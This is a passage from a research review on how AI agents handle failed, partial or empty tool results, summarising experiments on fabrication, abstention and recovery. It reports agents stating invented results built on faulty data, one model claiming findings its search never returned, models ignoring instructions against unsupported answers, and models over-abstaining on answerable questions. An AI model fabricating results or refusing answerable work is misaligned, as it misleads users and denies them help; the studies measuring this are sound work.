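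Across 2,100 runs with faults, they counted an answer as correct, as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported result, or as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The four agents varied widely:

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
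| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The two Llama models are from 2024, and the published tables cover only runs with faults, so some of the wrong answers from these weaker agents might be mistakes they would have made even with working tools.

The fabrication rate also varied with the type of fault. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of the runs assigned to partial data, compared with 16.4% for malformed output, 15.3% for denied permission and 14.7% for timeouts. Denied permission usually led to an honest failure (78.1%). In one partial-data case, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales file. The agent added them up without inventing any numbers and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

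The 38.3% is probably an underestimate. In about 101 of the 324 partial-data runs, the agent received undamaged data because it never made the targeted call or the fault changed nothing. But the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of agent explained 3.8%. The rest came from other sources, perhaps including the tasks.

#### Changing only the response

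Comparing the faults doesn't isolate the effect of partial data, because different faults affect different calls. In a further test on 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks, agents and faulty call the same and changed only the tool's response. The tool returned partial data, a valid but empty result, or a statement that the data was unavailable.

| Response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
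|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Data unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated answers more than twice as often when a tool returned partial data as when it returned an explicit denial. This is the best evidence that the content of the tool's response causes the difference. Most of the extra fabrications replaced correct answers, while the rate of honest failure barely changed. Agents that were told the data was unavailable often found another way to answer, but partial data gave them no obvious reason to look for one.

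The effect varied in strength between agents. DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 25% of the partial-data runs and in none of the runs with a denial. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 37% and 33%, respectively, so most of its fabrications must have had some other cause.

#### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behavior silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. They contrast this with another explanation, in which the agent keeps trying a broken tool, becomes confused and makes something up as it runs out of steps. If that were the main cause, fabrication should rise with the number of retries. For faults that never clear, it fell:

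| Retries of a visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

This table is weaker evidence for silent ingestion than it looks. Partial and malformed data don't produce a visible failure, so runs with these faults mostly fall in the first row however the agent judges the data. These runs account for roughly 60% of the fabrications in the table. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The table is evidence against the idea that repeated failures cause most fabrications, but it doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest.

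Kaynar and colleagues examined 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Some of these agents repeated the call once, so they may have detected a problem. There were too few runs with two or more repeats to tell whether repeating the call helps.

Written reasoning seems to give agents a chance to notice the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the short thought that the agents normally wrote before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. The added fabrications therefore replaced honest failures. On partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%.

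Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. In three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, the reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally well. This is possibly because Kraishan judged whether an agent had detected a fault by what it wrote after the call, so a reasoning model that detected the fault and changed course without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Kraishan also compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning.

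### Checking the answer against the data

If agents miss faulty data when it arrives, a later check might still catch the wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a language model whether each final answer was fabricated. The model did little better than chance, rejecting 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code.

The code first searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values. If it finds none of them, it sends the answer back to the agent. If the answer contains no value that the code can check, it prompts the agent to restate the result. A correct sum, average or count may not appear in any tool output, so the code recalculates these from the rows the agent retrieved before rejecting the answer.

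Answers that pass go to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checks only whether the agent has answered the question it was asked. If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. The model also monitors the run after the first error and can suggest a different approach.

With the full system, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the language model's final check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. The larger improvement can't be attributed to the code alone, because Sonnet is stronger than any of the agents it was advising. Claude Haiku's fabrications fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some of that loss may have come from the calculation check, which mistakenly rejected some correct answers.

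Opus 5.5, another Claude model, graded all the final answers against the known ones. It could have favored the one agent of the four that is also a Claude model. But the task left less room for judgment than Sethi's did, and two other Claude models agreed on 94% of a sample of grades.

The checks helped little with partial data. Fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1% with the full system, but was 40.7% with the version that left out the final language-model check. In the sales example, if the agent retrieves half of the rows and adds them up correctly, the code repeats the sum and also gets $32,000. The check has no access to the missing rows, so it can't detect that the total is incomplete. The system also acts only after an error appears, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

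Other automatic checks can also miss corrupted text that looks plausible. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from normal tool responses, such as which fields should be present. The system caught 25 of 30 faults that broke rules about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text while leaving it plausible.

General warnings didn't solve the problem either. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up values. Fabrication after denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but on partial data it went from 38% to 40%. Kraishan had two Claude models check every result, and the share of plausible wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An instruction to be honest about bad data only helps an agent that knows the data is bad. The status line might fail for the same reason, since most of Sethi's unsignalled failures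 were visible to anyone who read the response.

Whether missing data leaves an obvious gap also explains an apparent conflict between the two main experiments. In Sethi's experiment, cut-off responses led to dishonesty in only 3.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any unsignalled failure. Those responses ended before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. In Kaynar's tasks, the model could still calculate a total from the remaining rows.

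### Is an empty result safe?

Models rarely turn an empty result into a specific invented value. The dishonest rate in Sethi's test was 8.1%. In Kaynar's test, agents fabricated only slightly more often after an empty result than after an explicit denial.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, reports a much higher figure, with four models, including GPT-4o, fabricating in 56.6% of their responses to empty, null, malformed or incomplete data. The figure is high mostly because Singh defined fabrication strictly, counting "no transactions found" if the model presented it as a real result. In one example, a model's answer counted as fabrication because it told the user that no profile data was available for an account. The answer would have counted as honest if the model had said it was unable to retrieve the profile.

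Sethi and colleagues also treated "none" as a fabrication when the data was missing. But "none" is a natural answer to many of Singh's questions, which ask for lists of transactions, orders or audit events, and not to Sethi's, which ask for things like a balance or a blood test result.

A search tool can return an empty result even when matching records exist. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for employees with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero results and no error, because the service didn't recognize the term. An agent could easily conclude that these companies have no vice presidents.

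Li and colleagues ran twelve models on live services and looked at 94 runs that ended with such an empty result. In 41% of these runs, the models told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. They tried a different search value in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts worked. One model removed the filter and received more than 42 million records.

Models seldom invent a value from an empty result, but they often treat it as evidence that there is nothing to find.

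Li and colleagues fixed this problem for one parameter by listing its accepted values in the machine-readable description. The parameter accepted at least 18 department names, but its description had given only one as an example, and all 88 attempts to use it failed. After the change, none of 89 attempts failed. The models could now see the right values, and the software could reject a wrong one with an error that listed the alternatives. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose software they used to reach the services, but the fix doesn't depend on Monid.

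### Stronger models and wrong counts

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so stronger models might do better. Dip and colleagues tested three newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on a catalog of 400 records. The agents had to count the records that matched two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the service made a mistake, such as ignoring one condition, but still reported success and returned a number.

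Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of the faulty runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. The average for seven open models was 74.0%. Greater ability doesn't help much here, because the tool returns only a count, and an agent can't tell that the count is wrong by reading it more carefully.

More queries can expose the fault. Suppose a catalog contains 120 blood samples, of which 45 are from 2024. For any service that handles its filters correctly,

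count(blood, 2024) + count(blood, not 2024) = count(blood).

The correct counts are 45 and 75, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the year, it returns 120 for each, and the sum is 240 instead. Dip and colleagues had the software around the model run these extra queries automatically after each count.

Many models gave wrong counts even when the software detected the fault and warned them. With only a warning, the open models gave wrong counts in 70.1% of faulty runs. When they were also allowed to answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%. That permission alone had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 73.3%. The warning lowered Sol's rate to 11.3% but did not improve Luna's.

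Withholding the suspect count from the model was the most reliable method. This reduced wrong answers from the open models to 1.7%, but it also reduced correct answers in the faulty runs from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents nearly always reported that they couldn't determine the count. The check also misses some faults. On six new types of fault, it reduced wrong counts only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

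These experiments used test services, but real ones fail in similar ways. Dip and colleagues found at least one silent failure in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they examined. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

Agents then received documentation for nine of these services with one filter name slightly wrong. The open models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time and a correct one 3.5% of the time. When the software rejected any filter name that the service didn't list, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose to 70.8%. Signalling the failure let the agents correct their requests, whereas withholding a count mostly left them without an answer.

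## Saying that the answer cannot be found

A system that can't establish an answer can abstain. Whether this helps the user depends on what the system reports as missing and how likely the answer it withheld was to be right.

### What a non-answer can mean

Suppose a user asks when *Parasite*'s director was born, and the system doesn't give a year. Its reply could make one of four claims:

| Reply | What it claims | What would disprove it |
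|---|---|---|
| "These passages don't name the director." | The supplied sources lack a fact | A passage that names him |
| "I don't know." | The system has no answer it trusts, from sources or memory | A confident answer to the same question elsewhere |
| "No one knows." | The fact is unknown or doesn't exist | Any reliable source that gives it |
| "I won't say." | A rule forbids the answer | The absence of such a rule |

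Abstention, as used here, excludes refusals that follow a rule against answering, because the system may well have the answer. Xie and colleagues also leave safety refusals out of their refusal count.

If the sources given to a model don't name the director of *Parasite*, "not in these sources" is a true answer, but "I don't know" is false for most models, because they learned his name in training. "No one knows" is a claim about the world, so it needs more evidence than an empty search result.

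An agent can abstain on part of an answer and still give the rest. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, gives credit to an agent that labels which parts of its output it couldn't verify after a tool failed. It also gives credit for reporting that two sources conflict. An agent gets no credit if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete. By this standard, "The director is Bong Joon-ho, but I couldn't find his birth year" is a good abstention, and it leaves the user with only the birth year to look up.

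Agents perform much worse on some of these replies than on others. In Xie and colleagues' test, all ten models did best on questions with a false assumption, correctly refusing 17% to 59% of them. They correctly refused 11% to 27% of questions whose answer was unknown, and 1% to 12% of questions that left out a necessary detail. A search can return text that contradicts a false assumption, but it seldom returns a statement that nobody knows the answer.

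### When abstaining is the better choice

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule that makes the choice between answering and saying "I don't know" explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The model's instructions state the threshold t, which is between 0 and 1.

If the system's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

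p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0, where p is the system's confidence and t is the threshold. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. So the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A system that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

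Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that differ only in that one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, while the other always guesses and so scores higher. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

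Adding a search tool doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails. In the made-up *Parasite* pipeline, the penalty for wrong answers determines which version scores higher. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the version that always guesses scores 0.58, and the one that abstains after a wrong link scores 0.54. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the guessing version scores 0.58 − 3 × 0.42 = −0.68, and the abstaining version scores 0.54 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.36.

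The rule is harder to apply on long chains. A system that is 90% confident in each of three independent steps is only 73% confident in the final answer, so with t = 0.75 it should abstain even though each step is above the threshold. The rule also assumes that a non-answer scores zero. If a non-answer loses 0.2 points instead, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70 with the same penalty for wrong answers.

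A more basic problem is that the rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident but right only half the time will answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by changing t and seeing whether the model's error rate changes to match. Their argument shows what the scores reward, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from those rewards.

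### A search tool that can refuse

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when a search tool reports a failure instead of returning its usual passages. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 300 two-hop questions from HotpotQA.

The agent attempted each question twice. In one run, it searched an intact index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In the other, the search tool hid every passage from the articles that support the answer, typically about 30, and any other passage containing the answer. A correct answer in this second run could come only from the model's memory. Chandradevan and colleagues kept only questions whose answer was easy to find in the intact index and absent from the top 50 results once those passages were hidden.

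The agents could search up to eight times. The normal tool always returned passages, while the refusing tool returned only a short message for every search on an unanswerable question. In the main version, the message was that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents had not been told that the tool could do this.

The table shows results on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets. In each pair, the first number is for the normal tool and the second is for the refusing one.

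| Agent | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% |

The remaining runs ended without a final answer. The average abstention rate of the two Qwen3 models rose from 23% to 97%, and nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Haiku's abstention rate rose from 41% to 80% on the two-hop questions, but only from 16% to 34% on Natural Questions.

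Search-R1, a model that Jin and colleagues trained to issue its own searches, almost never abstained. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of these wrong runs, its reasoning included a supposed finding that the tool had never returned. For example, after four consecutive refusals, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius is the father of Laertes. This is true in *Hamlet*, but it is still hallucinated bridging because the tool had not returned it.

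These numbers don't show what agents do when they find one hop of a two-hop question but not the other, because the tool hid all the supporting articles and refused every search. The tool also never refused an answerable question, so the experiment couldn't show any loss of accuracy on those questions. Chandradevan and colleagues scored answers by matching text, which marks some right answers as wrong, so the error rates are upper limits.

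#### Wording the refusal

The exact message mattered, especially for Haiku. These are abstention rates on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets:

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, as usual | 13.8% | 28.2% |
| Passages with a low-confidence warning | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| An empty list | 91.2% | 48.5% |
| The bare code `NULL_RESULT` | 89.7% | 49.7% |
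| The code and an explanation | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| The code, the explanation and advice | 96.8% | 80.7% |

The warning advised agents to try a different query, or to answer "unknown" if the search results couldn't settle the question. It had almost no effect, probably because the search results still contained passages the agents could use. With the normal tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

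Chandradevan and colleagues also tried leaving the tool unchanged and adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before the question. The sentence told the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results contained no supporting evidence. For the Qwen3 models and Haiku, this raised average abstention only from 24% to 32%, compared with 84% for the explained refusal. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the added sentence was more effective than the refusal, raising abstention from 1% to 17% rather than to 3%.

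One possible reason is that developers train newer models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, because attackers can hide commands there. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also didn't combine the refusal with the system-prompt sentence for Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, which would have been the most informative test of those two models.

#### Was answering from memory a mistake?

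The basic prompt instructed the agents to answer using the search tool and to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer. It didn't forbid answering from memory, so an agent that remembered the answer could reasonably give it even if the search failed. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were right from memory on about 39% of the unanswerable questions after a refusal, and many users would be glad to have those answers.

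However, when they answered after a refusal, Sonnet was right only about 45% of the time and Opus about 49%. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, answering every question at that accuracy loses points for any threshold of 0.5 or higher, although lenient scoring might put both models slightly above 50%. They would do better to answer only the questions whose answers they recall reliably, but neither model did much of this.

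The sentence in the system prompt did forbid unsupported answers, but both models still gave them most of the time. That is harder to defend, although a model might have mistaken an irrelevant passage for evidence.

When Opus did follow the instruction, most of the answers it withheld were correct. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41% to 26% of the unanswerable questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. Sonnet's correct answers fell by three points and its wrong ones by six. The instruction concerns whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is likely to be right. An auditor needs answers the evidence supports, while someone with a casual question needs ones that are likely to be right, so an operator should decide which use the system is for and write the prompt to match.

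### An imperfect detector

In practice, a tool needs a detector to identify failed searches, and detectors such as Chen and colleagues' RINSE sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 questions, and its documents contain no answer to 200 of them. If the detector flags half of those 200 and 5% of the other 800, the assistant will correctly refuse 100 questions and wrongly refuse 40.

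Assume the assistant abstains after every refusal and otherwise answers. It gets 80% of the answerable questions right and none of the unanswerable ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 640 | 360 | 0 |
| This detector | 608 | 252 | 140 |
| Perfect detector | 640 | 160 | 200 |

The detector prevents 108 wrong answers but also 32 right ones, a trade-off most companies would accept. It is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 points (32/108), which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.23.

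The result depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 20 of the 1,000 were, the same detector would catch 10 of them and wrongly refuse 49 others, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. These refusals would prevent about 20 wrong answers but also 39 right ones. The detector would then be worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least about 2 points.

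Chandradevan and colleagues simulated a detector with these error rates for Qwen3-8B, applying them to each search. Wrong answers on the unanswerable questions fell from 82% to 59%, while accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed, partly because the agent got only about 30% of them right to begin with. A false refusal therefore usually affected a question the agent would have missed anyway.

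Actual detectors did worse. With Qwen3-8B, a detector that used only search scores refused 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA ones. A language model that read the passages refused 61% and 71%, but it also refused about 30% of the answerable questions. With Haiku, the language-model detector cut accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions from 54% to 45%.

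A better detector barely helps an agent that ignores refusals. Even perfect detection raised abstention by only about two points for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An operator who needs those models to abstain would probably have to block the answer in software.

### Stopping in time

Most search tools can't refuse a query, so an agent has to recognize for itself when a source has stopped being useful. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do this easily but rarely act on it.

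One experiment gave agents HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs and a limit of eight actions. To simulate a broken source, the researchers replaced the search results with paragraphs from other questions. Sometimes the source recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately wasn't always right. After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

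The models labeled a broken source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of these on its own, but got 114 right when the software made it answer at that point.

In this experiment, stopping meant giving an answer rather than reporting failure, and the scoring gave no credit for abstention. When the smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, stopped, their answers were right only 15% to 17% of the time, compared with at most 7% when they continued. With any serious penalty for errors, saying "I couldn't find it" would be better than either.

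To find out what makes agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. They took the probability that an agent answered when every result so far had looked useless, and subtracted the probability that it answered when an earlier result had looked useful but the latest one hadn't. If agents stop because useless results accumulate, the difference should be positive. It was negative for all four open models, ranging from −0.11 to −0.02.

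Extra instructions changed when the agents stopped, but mostly not why:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. If the source was going to recover after three failures, the model had already answered on 55% of questions before it saw a real result.
- A stated limit of eight actions made the smaller models wait for the last one. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16, the models waited for the sixteenth action and were no more successful.
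- A written rule to answer after five useless results had a partial effect on two of the four open models.
- A running count of useless results, shown at every step, didn't make the models stop on the count.

Enforcing the rule in software worked better. After five useless results in a row, the agent's only remaining action was to answer. This raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

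Qwen3-8B may have behaved so differently in the two experiments because unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, it searched fewer than two times on average before answering, usually wrongly. It was given the best remaining matches from 21 million passages, and some of them must have looked like answers. When Zhang and colleagues used more plausible passages, the models judged them less accurately but still called at least 76% of the results useless. The prompts also differed, so the passages may not fully explain the difference.

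### Abstaining when the answer is available

A strict enough instruction can make a model abstain on questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When it was given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly.

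It even did slightly worse with normal search results (77.6%) than with none. For example, it had learned that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search results left out that fact.

The model did exactly as instructed, and "not in these sources" was the correct report every time. The fault was in the prompt, which forbade answering from memory when the questions were about famous people and places. The result comes from one small model and 37 different questions, so it doesn't show that models in general obey such a prompt this completely. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 clearly didn't obey a similar one.

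Models also abstain when the passages do contain the answer. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues measured this in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) with 54 questions about invented companies and people, in Japanese and in English translation. Each question came with at least eight documents, and the prompt told the model to report when it lacked evidence. For another 60 questions, the evidence was missing, contradictory or cut off, so abstaining was correct. The rates below average the two languages.

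| Model | Over-abstention | Correct handling of bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at detecting bad evidence but also needlessly abstained the most. GPT-5 was nearly as good at detecting bad evidence and needlessly abstained a quarter as often, so a model can be cautious without abstaining as much as Claude did. Llama did badly on both measures. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the sample is small. Claude needlessly abstained on 8 of 54 questions in Japanese and 20 of the same 54 in English, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

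Itai and colleagues found that models often abstained when a long table had been split into pieces and shuffled, and that weaker models gave up when they couldn't follow the reasoning. In such cases, "I can't work this out" is accurate, but "the documents don't contain the answer" is false. A user given the second reply might look for another document instead of rereading the table.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

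Instructing a model to abstain helps only if it is visible that the answer is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models on the same questions with missing and with misleading evidence. In the missing version, all five passages were on related subjects but lacked the answer. In the misleading version, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong answer of the same type. For a question about who sang a certain song, for instance, Setiawan changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

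When explicitly told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. Of the answers given to misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate on these questions only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

The near-perfect result on missing evidence is surprising, because Chen and colleagues' small models were given a similar instruction and still answered at least 40% of questions with insufficient evidence. The output format may explain some of the difference. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", much like Sethi and colleagues' status line. Even without the instruction to abstain, most of these models answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence.

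Answering from the misleading passage may not be a failure of abstention. By Joren and colleagues' definition, evidence can be sufficient and wrong, and a reader with only the altered passage would have no reason to doubt it. The models couldn't often have caught the error from memory, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. But the experiment does show that an instruction about insufficient evidence offers little protection against false evidence.

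With the instruction to abstain, the models answered 14% to 28% of the misleading two-hop questions from HotpotQA, compared with 43% to 74% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests the difference arises because replacing a name often breaks the link between hops. If one passage credits *Parasite* to Park Chan-wook and the next gives Bong Joon-ho's birth year, the two passages no longer connect, and the model may treat the fact as missing.

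Setiawan also had each model answer once without passages, and abstain if that answer was confident and disagreed with the one from the passages. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%. But when all the passages were genuine, the check made the models abstain on about half of the questions they had answered correctly without it. A check that compared each passage with the answer given without passages did nearly as well on the misleading questions (14.0%) and discarded 31% of the correct answers.

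A reply that declines to answer can still repeat a false fact. When Fasolino altered the passages, 57.6% of the replies that repeated a planted value also declined to commit to an answer. A program that searches only for "Not enough information" would count those replies as safe, although the user would have read the wrong name or number.

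## Searching again, changing the plan or asking for help

An agent that notices a missing fact can often still find it. Which repair works depends on why the fact is missing:

| Repair | When it can work | *Parasite* example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | The tool failed temporarily | The search timed out, so the agent runs it again |
| Reword the query | The source has the fact, but the query missed it | Add "2019 film" to exclude pages about biology |
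| Take another route to the same fact | The usual source is broken or incomplete, but another one has the fact | Look up the director in a film database |
| Change the sub-questions | The planned steps lead nowhere | Find out which award the film won and who collected it |
| Ask a person | Only the user knows | Ask which film called *Parasite* the user means |

Searching again, changing the plan or asking for help can't find a fact that doesn't exist, such as the host of the 2050 Olympics in Xie and colleagues' test. In that case, the agent should report that it can't answer.

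Asking a person is a repair only if the agent uses the reply to continue. The scoring rules in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) make a similar distinction. A hospital agent that takes a patient's name verbally and stores the registration data locally gets credit for recovery, because the registration moves forward. Reassuring the patient or passing the case to staff gets no credit for recovery, although either may be right.

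### Retrying or taking another route

Retrying works only if something changes between attempts. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of arithmetic steps, with 30 runs for each of five kinds of failure. When a tool failed, the agent did the arithmetic itself and always recovered, but its recovery rate fell to 70% when the same kind of task had a business setting. It never recovered from misleading context, conflicting results or acting too early, even when it retried. The fault was still in the prompt on the second attempt, so the agent repeated its mistake.

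*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze to test whether agents choose a suitable repair. ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding Apple's share price in euros. Each task comes in one version without faults and four with a fault, making 2,000 versions in total.

The faults are either signalled or unsignalled, and either temporary or permanent. An error code often indicates the right repair. "Service Temporarily Unavailable" suggests a retry, while "Tool Permanently Removed" means the agent needs another tool. Unsignalled faults return obviously wrong data, such as a negative stock count, or Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's.

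The recovery rate is the share of runs reaching the fault in which the agent made a valid repair, whether or not it later completed the task. These averages cover nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| Fault | Valid repair | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled, temporary | Retry | 81.4% |
| Signalled, permanent | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 38.1% |
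| Unsignalled, temporary | Notice the bad data, then retry | 27.7% |
| Unsignalled, permanent | Notice the bad data, then use another route or stop | 17.6% |

On average, the agents recovered from unsignalled faults about 37 percentage points less often than from signalled ones. But even when the tool reported a permanent failure, they usually failed to recover, so detecting the problem is only part of the difficulty.

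The models did especially badly on tasks with only one possible route, where the correct response to a permanent failure was to stop and report that the task couldn't be completed. Without the warning, no model succeeded on more than 9% of these tasks when the failure was signalled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 6%, compared with 55% when a direct substitute was available. The standard prompt probably made this worse, because it told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping.

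ToolMaze's warning told agents to check whether each result made sense, and to stop and explain if no approach worked. It raised Claude's success rate on temporary errors from 49% to 75.5%, close to its 77% without faults, and Gemini's on unsignalled temporary faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. Warnings did little for the partial data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, probably because a missing half of a table is much harder to notice than a negative stock count. ToolMaze used the warning only on tasks with faults, so it doesn't show whether the warning also makes agents reject good data.

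Zhu and colleagues also report that a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. The comparison covers six open models that also differ in training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Finding another route

An agent may know that it needs another way to solve a problem and still not find one. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 database questions, which they had to answer by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions, one calling a single function and another combining two or more. In half of the experiment, the software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and told the agent to try a different one.

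Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o and from 64.1% to 35.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B. These are old models, but the breakdown of their errors is still useful. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it.

When Wang and colleagues put only three functions in the prompt, including all the ones needed, disabling one affected Qwen only slightly. So the main problem was finding the alternative, not switching to it. Some loss of accuracy is also unavoidable for an imperfect agent, because disabling a function leaves it one way to succeed instead of two.

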